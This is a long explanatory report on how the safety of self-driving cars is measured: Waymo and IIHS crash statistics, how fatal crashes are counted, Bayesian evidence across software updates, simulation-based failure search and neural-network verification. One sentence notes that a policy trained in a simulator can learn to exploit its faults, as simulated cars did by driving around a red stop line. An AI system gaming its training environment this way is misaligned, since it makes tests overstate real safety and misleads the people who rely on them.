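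All these figures assume that the risk is the same in every mile, the software never changes, and the test roads resemble the roads where people will use the car. Suppose the test miles include no ice, ice makes up 1% of later driving, and the car causes 100 times as many deaths per mile on ice as the average human driver causes across all conditions. Averaged over all the car's driving, crashes on ice alone would then cause as many deaths per mile as human drivers do, and the test would not have detected the danger.

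The formulas also assume that the human rate is known. Kalra and Paddock point out that this rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and that many injuries and crashes go unreported. Accounting for uncertainty in the human rate requires even more miles.

### The record so far

On 24 September Waymo (2026) published results for its driverless cars up to the end of June. By then the cars had driven 271.3 million miles, about 92 million of them in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta. Waymo counts its crashes from the reports it must file with the federal regulator. Its human benchmark uses police records from the same counties, excludes freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where Waymo's cars drive most. The regulator estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not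 reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate by nearly half to include them.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, addressed the reporting problem by removing minor incidents from the robotaxi data and leaving the police figures unadjusted. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) reduced 1,692 federal records, covering 2021 to 2024, to 977 separate incidents, then read the descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. This left 64 crashes of driverless Waymo cars in 50 million miles. The judgement is subjective, but they kept the doubtful cases, which raises Waymo's crash count.

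| Source and outcome | Robotaxis, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo: any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Waymo: airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Waymo: serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Teoh and colleagues: crash worth reporting to police | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% (60–75%) |
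| Teoh and colleagues: injury crash | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% (68–89%) |

The intervals in the Waymo rows are calculated from the number of crashes, with the human rate taken as exact, so they leave out the considerable uncertainty in the benchmark. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Waymo's figure is for the busy streets where its cars drive and includes unreported crashes. Theirs is based on police reports from the whole urban area, including Oakland.

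Even so, the two methods agree closely on injuries, because Teoh and colleagues also applied a stricter test to the robotaxi crashes. If Waymo did not adjust for unreported human crashes, its overall reduction would fall from 82% to about 74%. The size of the advantage depends on the benchmark, but there is still an advantage under any reasonable choice among these.

Teoh and colleagues found a higher crash rate for Waymo than for human drivers in only one city, Austin, where the rates were 3.60 and 3.48 crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate is based on two crashes in 555,000 miles, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times it. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and reports 84% fewer injury crashes there than its benchmark.

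Nearly half of the remaining injury crashes in Waymo's data are rear-end collisions. Teoh and colleagues' results suggest that the other driver usually ran into the robotaxi. Waymo's cars hit the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did but were rear-ended only 40% less often, and the 40% difference could be due to chance.

No other company has a comparable record. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that companies must report crashes but not mileage, and that only Waymo publishes its driverless miles.

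### What the miles show about deaths

Waymo does not report deaths separately, because it considers its mileage too small for a statistical result. Its figures imply three crashes with a serious injury or death in 271.3 million miles, so at most three were fatal. Waymo leaves a crash out of this category if it cannot obtain the police report. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal robotaxi crash in their study period. In the same areas, human drivers were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles.

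At that rate, a fleet would average 1.1 fatal crashes in 50 million miles and would have none a third of the time, so the absence of deaths in the IIHS study is very weak evidence. Over 271.3 million miles, a fleet as deadly as human drivers would average 6.0 fatal crashes, with three or fewer about 15% of the time and two or fewer about 6% of the time. The record therefore suggests a lower death rate but does not establish one at the usual 5% level.

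Sources disagree about how to count fatal crashes. Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, reports that Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes by 127 million miles. That is one per 64 million miles, which looks worse than the American average of one death per 80 million. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replies that this compares fatal crashes per vehicle with deaths across all vehicles. If two cars each drive 100,000 miles and then collide, killing one person, there has been one death in 200,000 miles, but each car has been in a fatal crash after only 100,000. Counted per vehicle, as Waymo's crashes were, human drivers have a fatal crash every 56 million miles by The Argument's estimate, and every 45 million by Teoh and colleagues' figures.

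Philip Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon and a prominent critic of the industry's safety claims, divides each death among the vehicles involved. One crash involved three vehicles and the other seven, so Waymo's share was 0.47 deaths, compared with the 1.6 expected over 127 million miles at the average American rate. Neither crash was clearly the robotaxi's fault. In one, a speeding driver hit a line of stopped cars. In the other, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, and a different car then struck and killed the rider. But Koopman argues in *Blame-Free Robotaxi Crashes Are Still Crashes* that "no fatal crashes" and "no at-fault fatal crashes" are different claims. A fair comparison has to count crashes in which the robotaxi was blameless, because the human totals include blameless drivers.

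A fleet with two fatal crashes needs 286 million miles to show with 95% confidence that its rate is below 2.2 per 100 million miles, and a fleet with three needs 352 million. Waymo says it drives more than 4 million miles a week, so it could reach both distances by the end of 2026, but each further fatal crash adds about 65 million miles to the requirement. Zipper reports that Koopman estimates a clear comparison will take about 2 billion miles. At one death per 80 million miles, human drivers would cause 25 deaths over that distance, and a fleet with 16 or fewer would have shown an improvement.

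When Waymo was giving 50,000 rides a week, Koopman calculated in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that it would need about 20 years to drive 300 million miles. At its present rate, Waymo would drive that far in less than 18 months.

The Argument contends that nobody needs to wait, because a car that rarely injures people will rarely kill them. This is reasonable if robotaxi crashes turn fatal about as often as crashes involving human drivers, but they may not. Henry Liu, the University of Michigan researcher behind the rarity theorem, suggests that passengers may be less likely to wear seat belts in a robotaxi. Robotaxis can also make unusual errors. For example, a car run by the now-closed company Cruise dragged a pedestrian 20 feet after another vehicle knocked her into its path. Such errors could be too rare to affect an injury rate but still affect the number of deaths.

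### Empty cars, remote staff and human baselines

Waymo's cars drive about half their California miles with no passengers to injure. Koopman estimates that robotaxis should cause only a third as much harm to their occupants as ordinary taxis, even if they drive no better. A robotaxi that carries one passenger half the time averages 0.5 occupants, while a taxi that does the same averages 1.5 because it always has a driver.

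This objection is partly right. In Teoh and colleagues' study, 31 of the 64 crashed Waymo cars were empty, and 81% of those crashes caused only property damage, compared with 55% for occupied cars. But empty seats cannot explain the 68% reduction in crashes of all kinds. They also cannot explain the airbag figures, since Waymo says its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside.

Another problem is that Waymo's cars get help from remote staff. Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, argues that a safety claim is incomplete without details of how much human help the cars receive. Waymo replies that its staff supply information in unusual situations, and that an outside audit found its practice in line with industry standards. Outsiders can't tell from the audit how many crashes the staff prevented. Their help doesn't make the measured crash rate wrong,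 but the rate applies only to a service with that level of support. This is another reason why a good rate is evidence about Waymo's whole service and not about reinforcement learning alone.

Critics also object that Waymo compares its cars with a human average that includes drunk and distracted drivers and old cars. Waymo replies that this average describes the roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. It cites an insurance study of 25 million miles, in which its cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than the average vehicle and 90% fewer than recent models. Even if careful drivers in new cars crashed half as often as average, a Waymo crash rate 82% below average would still be 64% below theirs.

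Professional drivers are another possible baseline. A 2026 report by Impact NYC found that Waymo had fewer injury crashes than New York's existing for-hire fleet but a significantly higher rate of serious and fatal ones. Miller, who writes a transport newsletter, rejects that finding. Waymo's national record includes only three serious or fatal crashes, so any comparison of these rates is unreliable.

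Koopman also objects to baselines from the pandemic years, when traffic was unusual. Teoh and colleagues repeated their analysis without the 2021 data and reached the same conclusions. Koopman also argues that a robotaxi can shift risk onto others by stopping or braking without cause. Waymo's data include crashes in which a vehicle runs into a stopped robotaxi, but leave out those in which nothing touches the robotaxi, such as when a driver swerves around it and hits a cyclist. Police records also omit human-driven vehicles that weren't touched, so the two datasets are consistent, but this omission would hide a real difference if robotaxis cause more of these crashes.

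### New cities and larger fleets

A safety record from five cities may not hold in a sixth. As evidence that it can, Waymo cites Atlanta, where its cars had 87% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark over 8.6 million miles. This is good evidence that the record carries over between warm American cities, but much weaker evidence about winter driving, since Waymo acknowledges that none of the cities in its data gets appreciable snow. Liu adds that most of the miles come from streets with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or less.

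Expanding a fleet can expose new problems even in a familiar city. In *Robotaxi Scaling Is Just Beginning*, Koopman expects every tenfold increase in fleet size to turn another set of oddities into real hazards. If a fault occurs on average once in 100 million miles, a fleet driving 100,000 miles a week would encounter it about every 19 years, but a fleet driving 4 million miles a week would encounter it about every six months.

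### Carrying evidence across software updates

Waymo's 271 million miles come from many versions of its software. Koopman told Streetsblog NYC (2026) that "when you make a big change to software, you might find new problems," and he wants companies to "reset the odometer" after major updates. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because cars were driving past stopped school buses, and Cummings suggested that a faulty update might be the cause. Waymo did not address this directly, but said that every major update goes through rigorous testing. It defends pooling miles across versions by arguing that smaller samples have less statistical power and that recent versions supply most of the miles.

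Restarting the mileage count with each software version would still leave enough data to measure injury crashes. A version that stays in use for three months at 4 million miles a week covers 52 million miles. Over that distance, we would expect 196 injury crashes at the human benchmark rate and 35 at Waymo's present rate. A count of 35 would show a reduction of between 75% and 88% for that version alone. A new version as dangerous as human drivers would have about 15 injury crashes in its first week instead of 3, so the company could detect the problem quickly, though only after people had been hurt. Restarting the count would leave almost no evidence about deaths, because even at the human rate we would expect only about one fatal crash in 52 million miles.

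With Bayesian methods, an assessor can keep part of the old evidence. The methods start from the assessor's confidence before the driving begins and calculate how much the miles add to it. One of the researchers who reworked Kalra and Paddock's problem this way discusses the approach in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a thread on a system-safety mailing list. He or she calls it more realistic because nobody would put a car on the road without some prior grounds for confidence.

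The conservative version asks the assessor for very little. Suppose the assessor has confidence θ that the car's death rate is at or below a design goal ε, and wants to know whether it is below a higher, acceptable limit p. Many detailed beliefs fit that statement, and the method uses the least favourable one. If the car meets the goal, its rate is exactly ε. If it doesn't, its rate is only just above p, because a slightly unacceptable car is the bad car most likely to produce a clean record. After n miles without a death, the confidence that the rate is at most p is then

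θe^(−εn) / [ θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn) ]

Take p as the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and ε as a tenth of it.

| Confidence in the design goal before driving | Miles without a death to reach 95% confidence in the limit |
|---|---|
| 10% | 524 million |
| 50% | 300 million |
| 90% | 76 million |

An update lowers the assessor's starting confidence but need not eliminate it. Suppose the assessor is 95% sure that the old version met the design goal and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. The chance that either belief is wrong is at most 15%, so the assessor can be at least 85% sure that the new version meets the goal. The new version must then drive 123 million miles without a death for the assessor to be 95% confident that it meets the limit, compared with 300 million for a car that starts at 50%. Ten updates in a row, each with a 1% chance of making the car worse, can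 lower the starting confidence by up to ten percentage points.

The result depends heavily on the judgement that the new version is no worse. An engineer who changes one line of a hand-written rule can often say which situations the change affects, but retraining a network can alter its behaviour in any situation. This causes the "seesaw problem" that Liu describes. The 90% in the example therefore has to come from testing the new version before release, mostly in simulation.

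## Can simulation find the failures that ordinary testing misses?

Simulation lets testers find failures that ordinary testing would almost never reach, because they can deliberately make the traffic or the sensor errors worse. Estimating how often those failures would happen on real roads is harder, because it requires a simulator in which dangerous situations arise as often as they do in real traffic, and that is difficult to check.

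### Finding failures and estimating their rate

Searching for individual failures, which engineers call falsification, gives them specific crashes to study and fix. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, point out that finding any crash is easy, because an oncoming car can always swerve into the tested car's lane at the last moment. A useful search therefore favours crashes that are likely to happen. Even if it finds none, it may have missed some.

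A failure rate is the share of ordinary runs that end in failure. The simplest way to estimate it is Monte Carlo simulation, in which the simulator draws traffic and sensor errors at random, with their natural frequencies, and testers count the failures. If the true rate is p, the standard error after N runs, as a fraction of p, is

√( (1 − p) / (pN) )

If the true failure rate is one in a million, estimating it with a relative standard error of 10% takes about 10⁸ simulated runs, which would include about 100 failures. Getting within 10% of the true rate with 95% confidence takes nearly four times as many runs.

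In a recent study of a truck planner, described below, each simulated run took about 47 seconds. At that speed, 10⁸ runs would take 150 years on one machine, or cost about $1.6 million in rented computing. A large company could afford that once, but the result would cover only one manoeuvre and one version of the software.

### How importance sampling saves runs

Importance sampling can give the same precision with far fewer runs. Testers make dangerous events more common in the simulator, then give each failure a weight that corrects for this. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, write the estimate as

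(1/N) Σ w(xᵢ) × fail(xᵢ), with w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

Here x stands for everything random in a run, p(x) is its natural probability and q(x) is its probability in the altered simulator. The term fail(x) is 1 if the run ends in failure and 0 otherwise.

Suppose that in one merge out of 100,000, a truck driver speeds up to close the gap. The car then crashes one time in ten and never crashes otherwise, so the true crash rate is one in a million. If testers make the truck speed up in half of the runs, each crash gets a weight of 0.00001 / 0.5 = 0.00002. We would expect 95 crashes in 1,900 runs, which gives an estimate of 95 × 0.00002 / 1,900, or one in a million. Its standard error is about 10%, the same as for 100 million random runs.

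The estimate is correct on average as long as every possible failing run has some chance of occurring in the altered simulator. The ideal q would produce only failures, in their natural proportions, but finding it would require already knowing where all the failures are.

### How a poor choice goes wrong

An estimate can be correct on average and still be badly wrong in practice. Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, analyse a system that fails when its single input, drawn from a standard normal distribution, is either very high or very low. If it fails above 4 and below −3, the true failure rate is about one in 720, and nearly all the failures are at the low end.

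Testers who know only about the high failures might draw inputs centred on 4 instead of 0. After 10,000 runs, their estimate would be about one in 32,000, which is 44 times too low, with an apparent standard error of only 2%. The average over endless repetitions would still be correct, because about one run in 800 billion would land below −3 and receive a weight of nearly 500 million or more. In practice, nobody would ever see such a run. A merging test that concentrates on accelerating trucks could miss crashes with motorcycles in the same way and still have a small margin of error.

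Long runs cause another problem, because the weight of a run is the product of the weights of all its steps. Suppose testers shift a sensor's error by half a standard deviation at each of 100 steps. The weights still average 1, but half are below four millionths, so the average depends on a few rare, enormous weights.

One way to limit the weights is to leave some runs unaltered. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, draw each run from a mixture of the natural and altered distributions. If half the runs come from the natural one, no weight can exceed 2. They use this limit to prove an upper bound on the failure rate that holds with a chosen confidence after a finite number of runs. In a test on adaptive cruise control, the bound approached the true rate faster than a standard bound did.

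For very rare failures, however, this protection requires many more runs. With a half-and-half mixture and 95% confidence, the formula requires about 17 million runs without a failure to show a failure rate below one in a million, compared with 3 million for plain random testing.

### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to train an adversary that makes the tested system fail in a likely way. Lee and colleagues demonstrated it on an aircraft collision avoidance system, and *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended it to cars. The adversary controls whatever is random in the simulator, such as sensor errors or the movements of pedestrians, and needs no access to the inner workings of the tested system. Training works like this:

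1. The simulator sets up a scenario, such as a car cutting in ahead of a truck.
2. The adversary chooses a disturbance, for example an error of one metre in the truck's estimate of the car's position.
3. The tested system reacts, and the simulator moves everything forward by one step.
4. The adversary receives the logarithm of the disturbance's probability as its reward, so unlikely disturbances cost it more. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the run ends.
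5. If there was no collision, the adversary receives a large penalty, which is smaller if the vehicles came close to each other.
6. The learning algorithm adjusts the adversary, and a new run begins.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the adversary gets the highest reward by finding the most likely path to a collision. With normally distributed errors, one error of three standard deviations reduces the reward as much as nine errors of one standard deviation.

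The adversary is also a learned policy, so it too may converge on a poor solution. It often finds one kind of crash and repeats it.

Lee and colleagues also describe a differential version, which runs two systems in parallel and searches for failures that occur in only one of them. They used it to compare a new aircraft system with its predecessor. Developers of driving policies could use it after retraining to look for the new weaknesses that Henry Liu's "seesaw problem" predicts.

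### Diffusion-based failure sampling

Diffusion-based failure sampling looks for a variety of failures instead of the single most likely one. A diffusion model is a neural network that learns to turn random noise into new examples resembling its training data, and is best known for generating images. Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, train one to generate sequences of disturbances:

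1. Draw many sequences with their natural frequencies, simulate each one, and record how close it came to failure.
2. Set a threshold that separates the worst sequences, for example the worst 30%, from the rest.
3. Train the diffusion model on the recorded sequences, with closeness to failure as an input.
4. Use the model to generate sequences that should fall between the threshold and outright failure, simulate them, and add them to the collection.
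5. Move the threshold to the worst 30% of the new sequences, retrain on everything beyond the old threshold, and repeat until the threshold reaches failure.

Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues tested the diffusion method against a reference set of true failures, which they collected by random simulation. Their rarest case was a simulated lunar lander that misses its landing pad about once in 1.8 million runs. Collecting 1,000 of its failures took two billion random runs, equivalent to 520 days on one processor core. The diffusion method used 100,000 runs.

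The stress-testing adversary caused failures more often than the diffusion model but revealed far fewer of the different ways the lander could fail. After training, 91% of the adversary's runs ended in failure, compared with 67% of the diffusion model's. However, only 3% of the true failures had one of the adversary's failures close by, compared with 88% for the diffusion model.

*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports a similar contrast with the cross-entropy method, an older technique that fits a simple probability distribution to the failures. In one scenario, that technique produced too few failures of two common kinds and too many of a rare kind.

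Neither search method gives a failure rate by itself. To estimate one, Lipkis and Agogino (2023), in *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, use what an adversary has learned to choose the distribution for importance sampling. But if the adversary has learned only one kind of crash, the estimate can be far too low, as in Arief and colleagues' example.

### Testing a commercial truck planner

Researchers had tried both search methods mainly on simple academic driving programs. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, July 2026) applied them to a commercial planner. The team came from Stanford and Torc Robotics, a self-driving truck company that helped fund the work. They simulated a car cutting in ahead of a truck on a highway and added errors to the truck's estimate of the car's position. With the car 50 metres ahead, the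 lengthwise error had a standard deviation of 2 metres.

| Method | Test runs | Runs with a collision | Computing cost per collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 2,000 | 0% | none found |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | $0.02 |
| Diffusion-based failure sampling | 300 | 3.1% | $0.52 |

Each search method used 1,000 training runs in addition to its 300 other runs, for a total of 1,300, compared with 2,000 for the random test. Both search methods found collisions, while the random test found none.

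The 94.6% and 3.1% do not estimate how often the truck would crash on a road, because both methods choose sensor errors to cause collisions and Warner and colleagues did not weight the results to correct for this. The errors leading up to a collision had an average log-probability of −2,870 with stress testing and −1,491 with the diffusion method. Taken at face value, this makes the diffusion method's sequences about 10⁵⁹⁹ times as likely. That ratio is only a rough guide because the runs may have differed in length, but it shows how improbable the adversary's errors were.

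Only the random runs provide direct evidence of the collision rate, and they limit it only loosely. By the zero-failure formula, 2,000 runs without a collision are compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.15%, or one in 670 cut-ins, at 95% confidence. That limit applies only to this scenario and to the simulated errors, which Warner and colleagues chose as the largest a sensor should be allowed to make, without measuring a real sensor.

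The diffusion method's test runs included nine collisions. Warner and colleagues class four as unavoidable because preventing them would have required braking harder than the truck can, and they count the other five as planner failures. On average, the required braking rose above the truck's limit only 0.23 seconds before impact, so this criterion does not rule out that earlier braking would have prevented some of the four.

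In *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026) instead ask whether a careful and competent driver, as modelled in a UN regulation, would have avoided the same crash. Their method trains simulated vehicles to cause crashes that such a driver would avoid. In urban traffic, 88.7% of the crashes it produced were of this kind, about twice the share for the best earlier method. The share was 79.7% and 97.1% with two other driver models, so the number of failures blamed on a car depends partly on which driver model is used.

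To help engineers find causes, Warner and colleagues looked for common patterns in 300 of the stress-testing collisions. They condensed the sensor errors into three typical sequences, and replaying these caused collisions in every scenario they tried. The analysis also exposed a flaw in the adversary, which added unnecessary rightward errors to increase its reward, even though the leftward errors caused the collisions.

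The truck's planner generates candidate paths, selects among them using a hierarchy of rules, and refines the result by numerical optimisation, with separate safety overrides. The study is good evidence that these searches work on a planner whose failures are too rare for a modest random test to find. Because the planner was not a learned policy, the study does not show how a learned policy would fail. Testers could apply both methods to a learned policy unchanged, because neither uses information about the planner's internal workings.

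### Recovering a crash rate from hostile traffic

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues went further and estimated a crash rate. They used the dense learning method described earlier to train the traffic around the tested car. Nearly all the simulated vehicles behave like recorded drivers. At critical moments, a neural network sets the probability that the most threatening vehicle makes a hostile manoeuvre, such as cutting in. The program uses this probability and the natural one to calculate the weight of every run.

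Most steps remain unchanged, which keeps the product of the weights from growing out of control. *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (2021), by the same group, introduced these sparse changes.

The network earns a higher reward when its choices make the crash estimate less noisy. But a network that learns only from its own choices can lower the apparent noise by avoiding crashes that are hard to measure. When Feng and colleagues trained a network this way, it underestimated the crash rate, so they used off-policy learning, with data from a fixed policy that gave the hostile manoeuvre a probability of 1%.

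They first tested the method entirely in simulation, on 400-metre stretches of a two-lane highway. The car crashed in 3.21 of every 1,000 runs with hostile traffic. They weighted each of these crashes to count, on average, as about one 20,000th of a crash. The weighted rate matched, within the margin of error, the 1.58 crashes per 10 million runs they found in ordinary simulated traffic. Estimating the rate to within 30%, at 90% confidence, took about 91,000 runs with hostile traffic. Ordinary traffic required 190 million, about 2,100 times as many.

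They then tested a real car, a Lincoln MKZ hybrid running the open-source driving system Autoware. It drove on a four-kilometre highway loop at the American Center for Mobility in Michigan and on the urban test track at Mcity, while a simulator supplied virtual traffic that reacted to its movements. The estimates reached the same precision after 156 tests on the highway and 117 on the urban track. Feng and colleagues calculate that they would have needed 25 million and 21 million tests in ordinary traffic, about 160,000 and 180,000 times as many.

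The simulation results are stronger evidence for the method than the track results, because Feng and colleagues checked the simulation results against 234 million ordinary runs. They couldn't check the track results the same way, because that would have taken 25 million laps. On the tracks they also used simplified models of human drivers, partly because the full models would still have required around 10,000 laps.

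The track tests measured planning and control but not perception, because the car received the positions of the virtual vehicles by radio and did not have to detect them. Like the truck study, the tests did not involve a learned driving policy, since a conventional planner made the car's decisions.

### Can the simulator be believed?

Importance sampling estimates the crash rate in simulated traffic, so any error in how that traffic is modelled carries over to the estimate. Even small errors can matter a lot because crashes happen in extreme cases. Suppose the smallest gap during a simulated merge averages 20 metres, with a standard deviation of 4 metres, and a gap below 4 metres means a crash. If gaps are normally distributed, about one merge in 32,000 ends in a crash. If the standard deviation on real roads is 5 metres, the rate is about one in 1,500, so the simulator's crash rate would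 be 22 times too low even though its average gap was correct.

Yan, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism*, compared simulated drivers with real ones at a busy two-lane roundabout in Ann Arbor. They trained a network on recorded traffic and ran it for about 15,000 simulated hours. The simulated traffic had 1.25 crashes per 10,000 kilometres, compared with 1.21 in reality.

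That agreement is limited evidence of the model's realism, because Yan and colleagues had adjusted the model to match the real crash rate and mix of crash types. When two simulated vehicles are about to collide, the program either allows the crash or corrects their paths, and the adjustment sets how often it does each. The model also closely reproduced the distances between vehicles in near misses and the time between one vehicle leaving a spot and another entering it. These are better tests, since Yan and colleagues do not report adjusting the model to fit them. But the results cover how human drivers behave around each other, and Yan and colleagues note that people may drive differently around an automated car.

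Warner and colleagues argue that a sensor with smaller errors than their model allows should be at least as safe as their results imply. That holds only if real errors also follow the model's pattern over time. Their model draws a new error at every step, whereas a camera dazzled by the sun may stay wrong for several seconds. With independent draws, the chance that ten errors in a row all exceed two standard deviations in a given direction is about 4 in 10¹⁷. If one error persists for all ten steps, the chance is about 2%. A sensor whose errors are no larger than the model allows could therefore still cause collisions far more often than the model predicts.

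Some newer closed-loop simulators rely on a world model, a network that predicts how the scene will change after each of the car's actions. *PerlAD* uses a prediction model in a similar way to move the other vehicles. World models learn from recordings that contain very few crashes, so they have little data on the events that matter most in a safety test. A search for failures may therefore find mistakes in the world model instead of the driving policy.

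Fresh road data could reduce such errors. Yongzhi Liu (2026), in *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation*, proposes a simulator that reconstructs scenes from vehicle and roadside data, ranks them by risk and reruns the most dangerous ones. Liu evaluated the idea only in simulation, and acknowledges that its usefulness depends on the model's accuracy and on how well the results transfer to real roads.

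A large fleet makes a more direct check possible. At Waymo's present rate, a software version used for three months would have about 35 injury crashes. The company could record its simulator's prediction before release and compare it with the actual count. Chance typically moves a count of 35 by about 6, so the comparison would show that a prediction of 10 or 80 crashes was wrong. Three months of driving would include too few deaths to check a prediction about them.

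### The value of a correct estimate in a wrong simulator

As with training in a simulator, running more tests cannot correct for unrealistic traffic, but the individual failures found can still be useful. If a search finds that a truck brakes too late after a particular sequence of sensor errors, engineers can reproduce that sequence on a test track, even if it is more or less common in the simulator than on real roads.

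Comparisons between two versions of a policy may also hold despite the simulator's errors. If a new version crashes half as often as the old one in simulation, it may do so on the road too, provided that the errors affect both versions equally. That is doubtful when the new version has trained in the same simulator, because it may have learned to exploit the simulator's faults, as Sisask and colleagues' simulated cars did when they drove around the red stop line.

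Wrong frequencies are the easiest fault to repair. In the accelerating truck example, suppose road data later show that drivers close the gap in one merge out of 10,000 rather than one in 100,000. Testers can multiply the weight of each crash by ten to get the new crash rate, one in 100,000, without running the simulator again. But if the simulator contains no motorcycles, changing the weights won't show how the car behaves near one.

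## What can proofs and runtime safeguards guarantee?

Simulation checks one run at a time, while a proof can cover every case within stated limits, including cases nobody thought to test. So far, researchers have proved such results only for small driving networks in simple traffic. Engineers more often leave the policy unverified and add a safeguard that blocks dangerous actions while the car drives. Either kind of guarantee can fail if its assumptions about the sensors, the other road users or the road are wrong.

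### Bounding a network's output

Many networks consist of units that each add up their weighted inputs and replace a negative total with zero. Given the range of every input, a verifier (a program that searches for proofs) can calculate the range of every unit's output, layer by layer.

Take a tiny network with one such unit, which controls the brakes of a car approaching a stationary queue. From the gap g in metres and the speed v in metres per second, it computes how hard to brake, in metres per second squared:

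b = 5 − max(0, 0.05g − 0.1v − 0.5)

Suppose the gap g is between 60 and 62 metres and the speed v is between 19 and 20 metres per second. Then 0.05g is between 3.0 and 3.1, and 0.1v is between 1.9 and 2.0. The unit's output is between 0.5 and 0.7, and the car's braking is between 4.3 and 4.5. This short calculation covers infinitely many combinations of gap and speed.

In larger networks the ranges soon become too wide, because the method ignores how the units depend on each other. For example, subtracting a quantity between 0 and 1 from itself always gives 0, but calculating with the ranges alone gives anything from −1 to 1. A verifier can regain precision by separately analysing the cases where a unit's total is positive and where it is negative. A network with 100 units has up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, combinations of these cases, so practical tools split only the units where it helps most.

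### From the network to the moving car

Each action changes the network's next inputs, so a bound on the braking alone does not show that the car stops in time. Reachability analysis follows the car and the network together. It starts with a set of possible states, bounds the network's output over that set, calculates every state the car could be in at the next decision, and repeats. If no set along the way includes a collision, no state in the original set leads to one.

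Suppose the car in the example decides once a second. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume only that it brakes at 4 to 5 metres per second squared, and check at each step that the network stays within that range.

| Time (s) | Speed (m/s) | Gap (m) | Network's braking (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19–20 | 60–62 | 4.3–4.5 |
| 1 | 14–16 | 42–45.5 | 4.6–5 |
| 2 | 9–12 | 28–34 | 4.7–5 |
| 3 | 4–8 | 18–27.5 | 4.5–5 |
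| 4 | 0–4 | 12–25.9 | 4.2–5 |
| 5 | 0 | 10–25.9 | |

The car therefore stops at least 10 metres short of the queue from every starting point. A car that starts 60 metres away at 20 metres per second actually stops about 18 metres short. The 8-metre difference is imprecision that built up over the five steps. If the requirement were a margin of 15 metres, the car would meet it, but this calculation could not prove that. Verifiers report such cases as "unknown".

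### What current tools can verify

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four tools performed on 12 problems of this kind. In one, a network with five layers of 20 units controls a car following another that starts 79 to 100 metres ahead and suddenly slows down. The following car must keep a gap of at least 10 metres plus the distance it travels in 1.4 seconds. All four tools proved that it does so for the next five seconds, each taking at most 3.2 seconds.

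The networks in the 12 problems have at most 1,000 neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs, whereas GIGAFLOW's self-play policy has six million parameters. Some proofs are hard even for these small networks. To verify one that flies a small drone, one tool had to divide the starting states into 1,024 pieces and took almost an hour. Another tool succeeded only after shrinking the range of each starting value to a hundredth of its width.

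*ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) used 12 problems. Sasaki and colleagues used the same 12 in 2026 and found almost the same set of proved and unproved cases, though one tool's longest proof took 14 minutes instead of 40.

The way a network is trained can make it easier to verify. Two networks learned through reinforcement learning to steer a robot around an obstacle. A tool called CORA took 412 seconds to verify the one trained in the usual way, on individual states, and 2.3 seconds to verify the one trained on sets of nearby states. But no tool has yet verified another reinforcement learning network, which docks a spacecraft, over its full range of starting states.

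Verifiers can handle much larger networks if they check only the network's response to a limited set of inputs, without modelling the car. For example, they can check whether small changes to an image alter the label the network gives it. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) lists test networks with up to 138 million parameters. Eleven teams entered that contest, up from eight the year before (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

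The tools can be wrong, so the contest deducts 150 points for an incorrect answer and awards 10 for a correct one. Many of the algorithms also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that a case very close to the limit can pass or fail depending on the rounding.

### Cameras and crowded roads

In the car-following problem, the network receives exact distances and speeds, so five ranges describe its inputs. Nobody can describe camera images this way, because no set of limits on each pixel's brightness would include every picture of a truck 40 metres ahead and exclude everything else.

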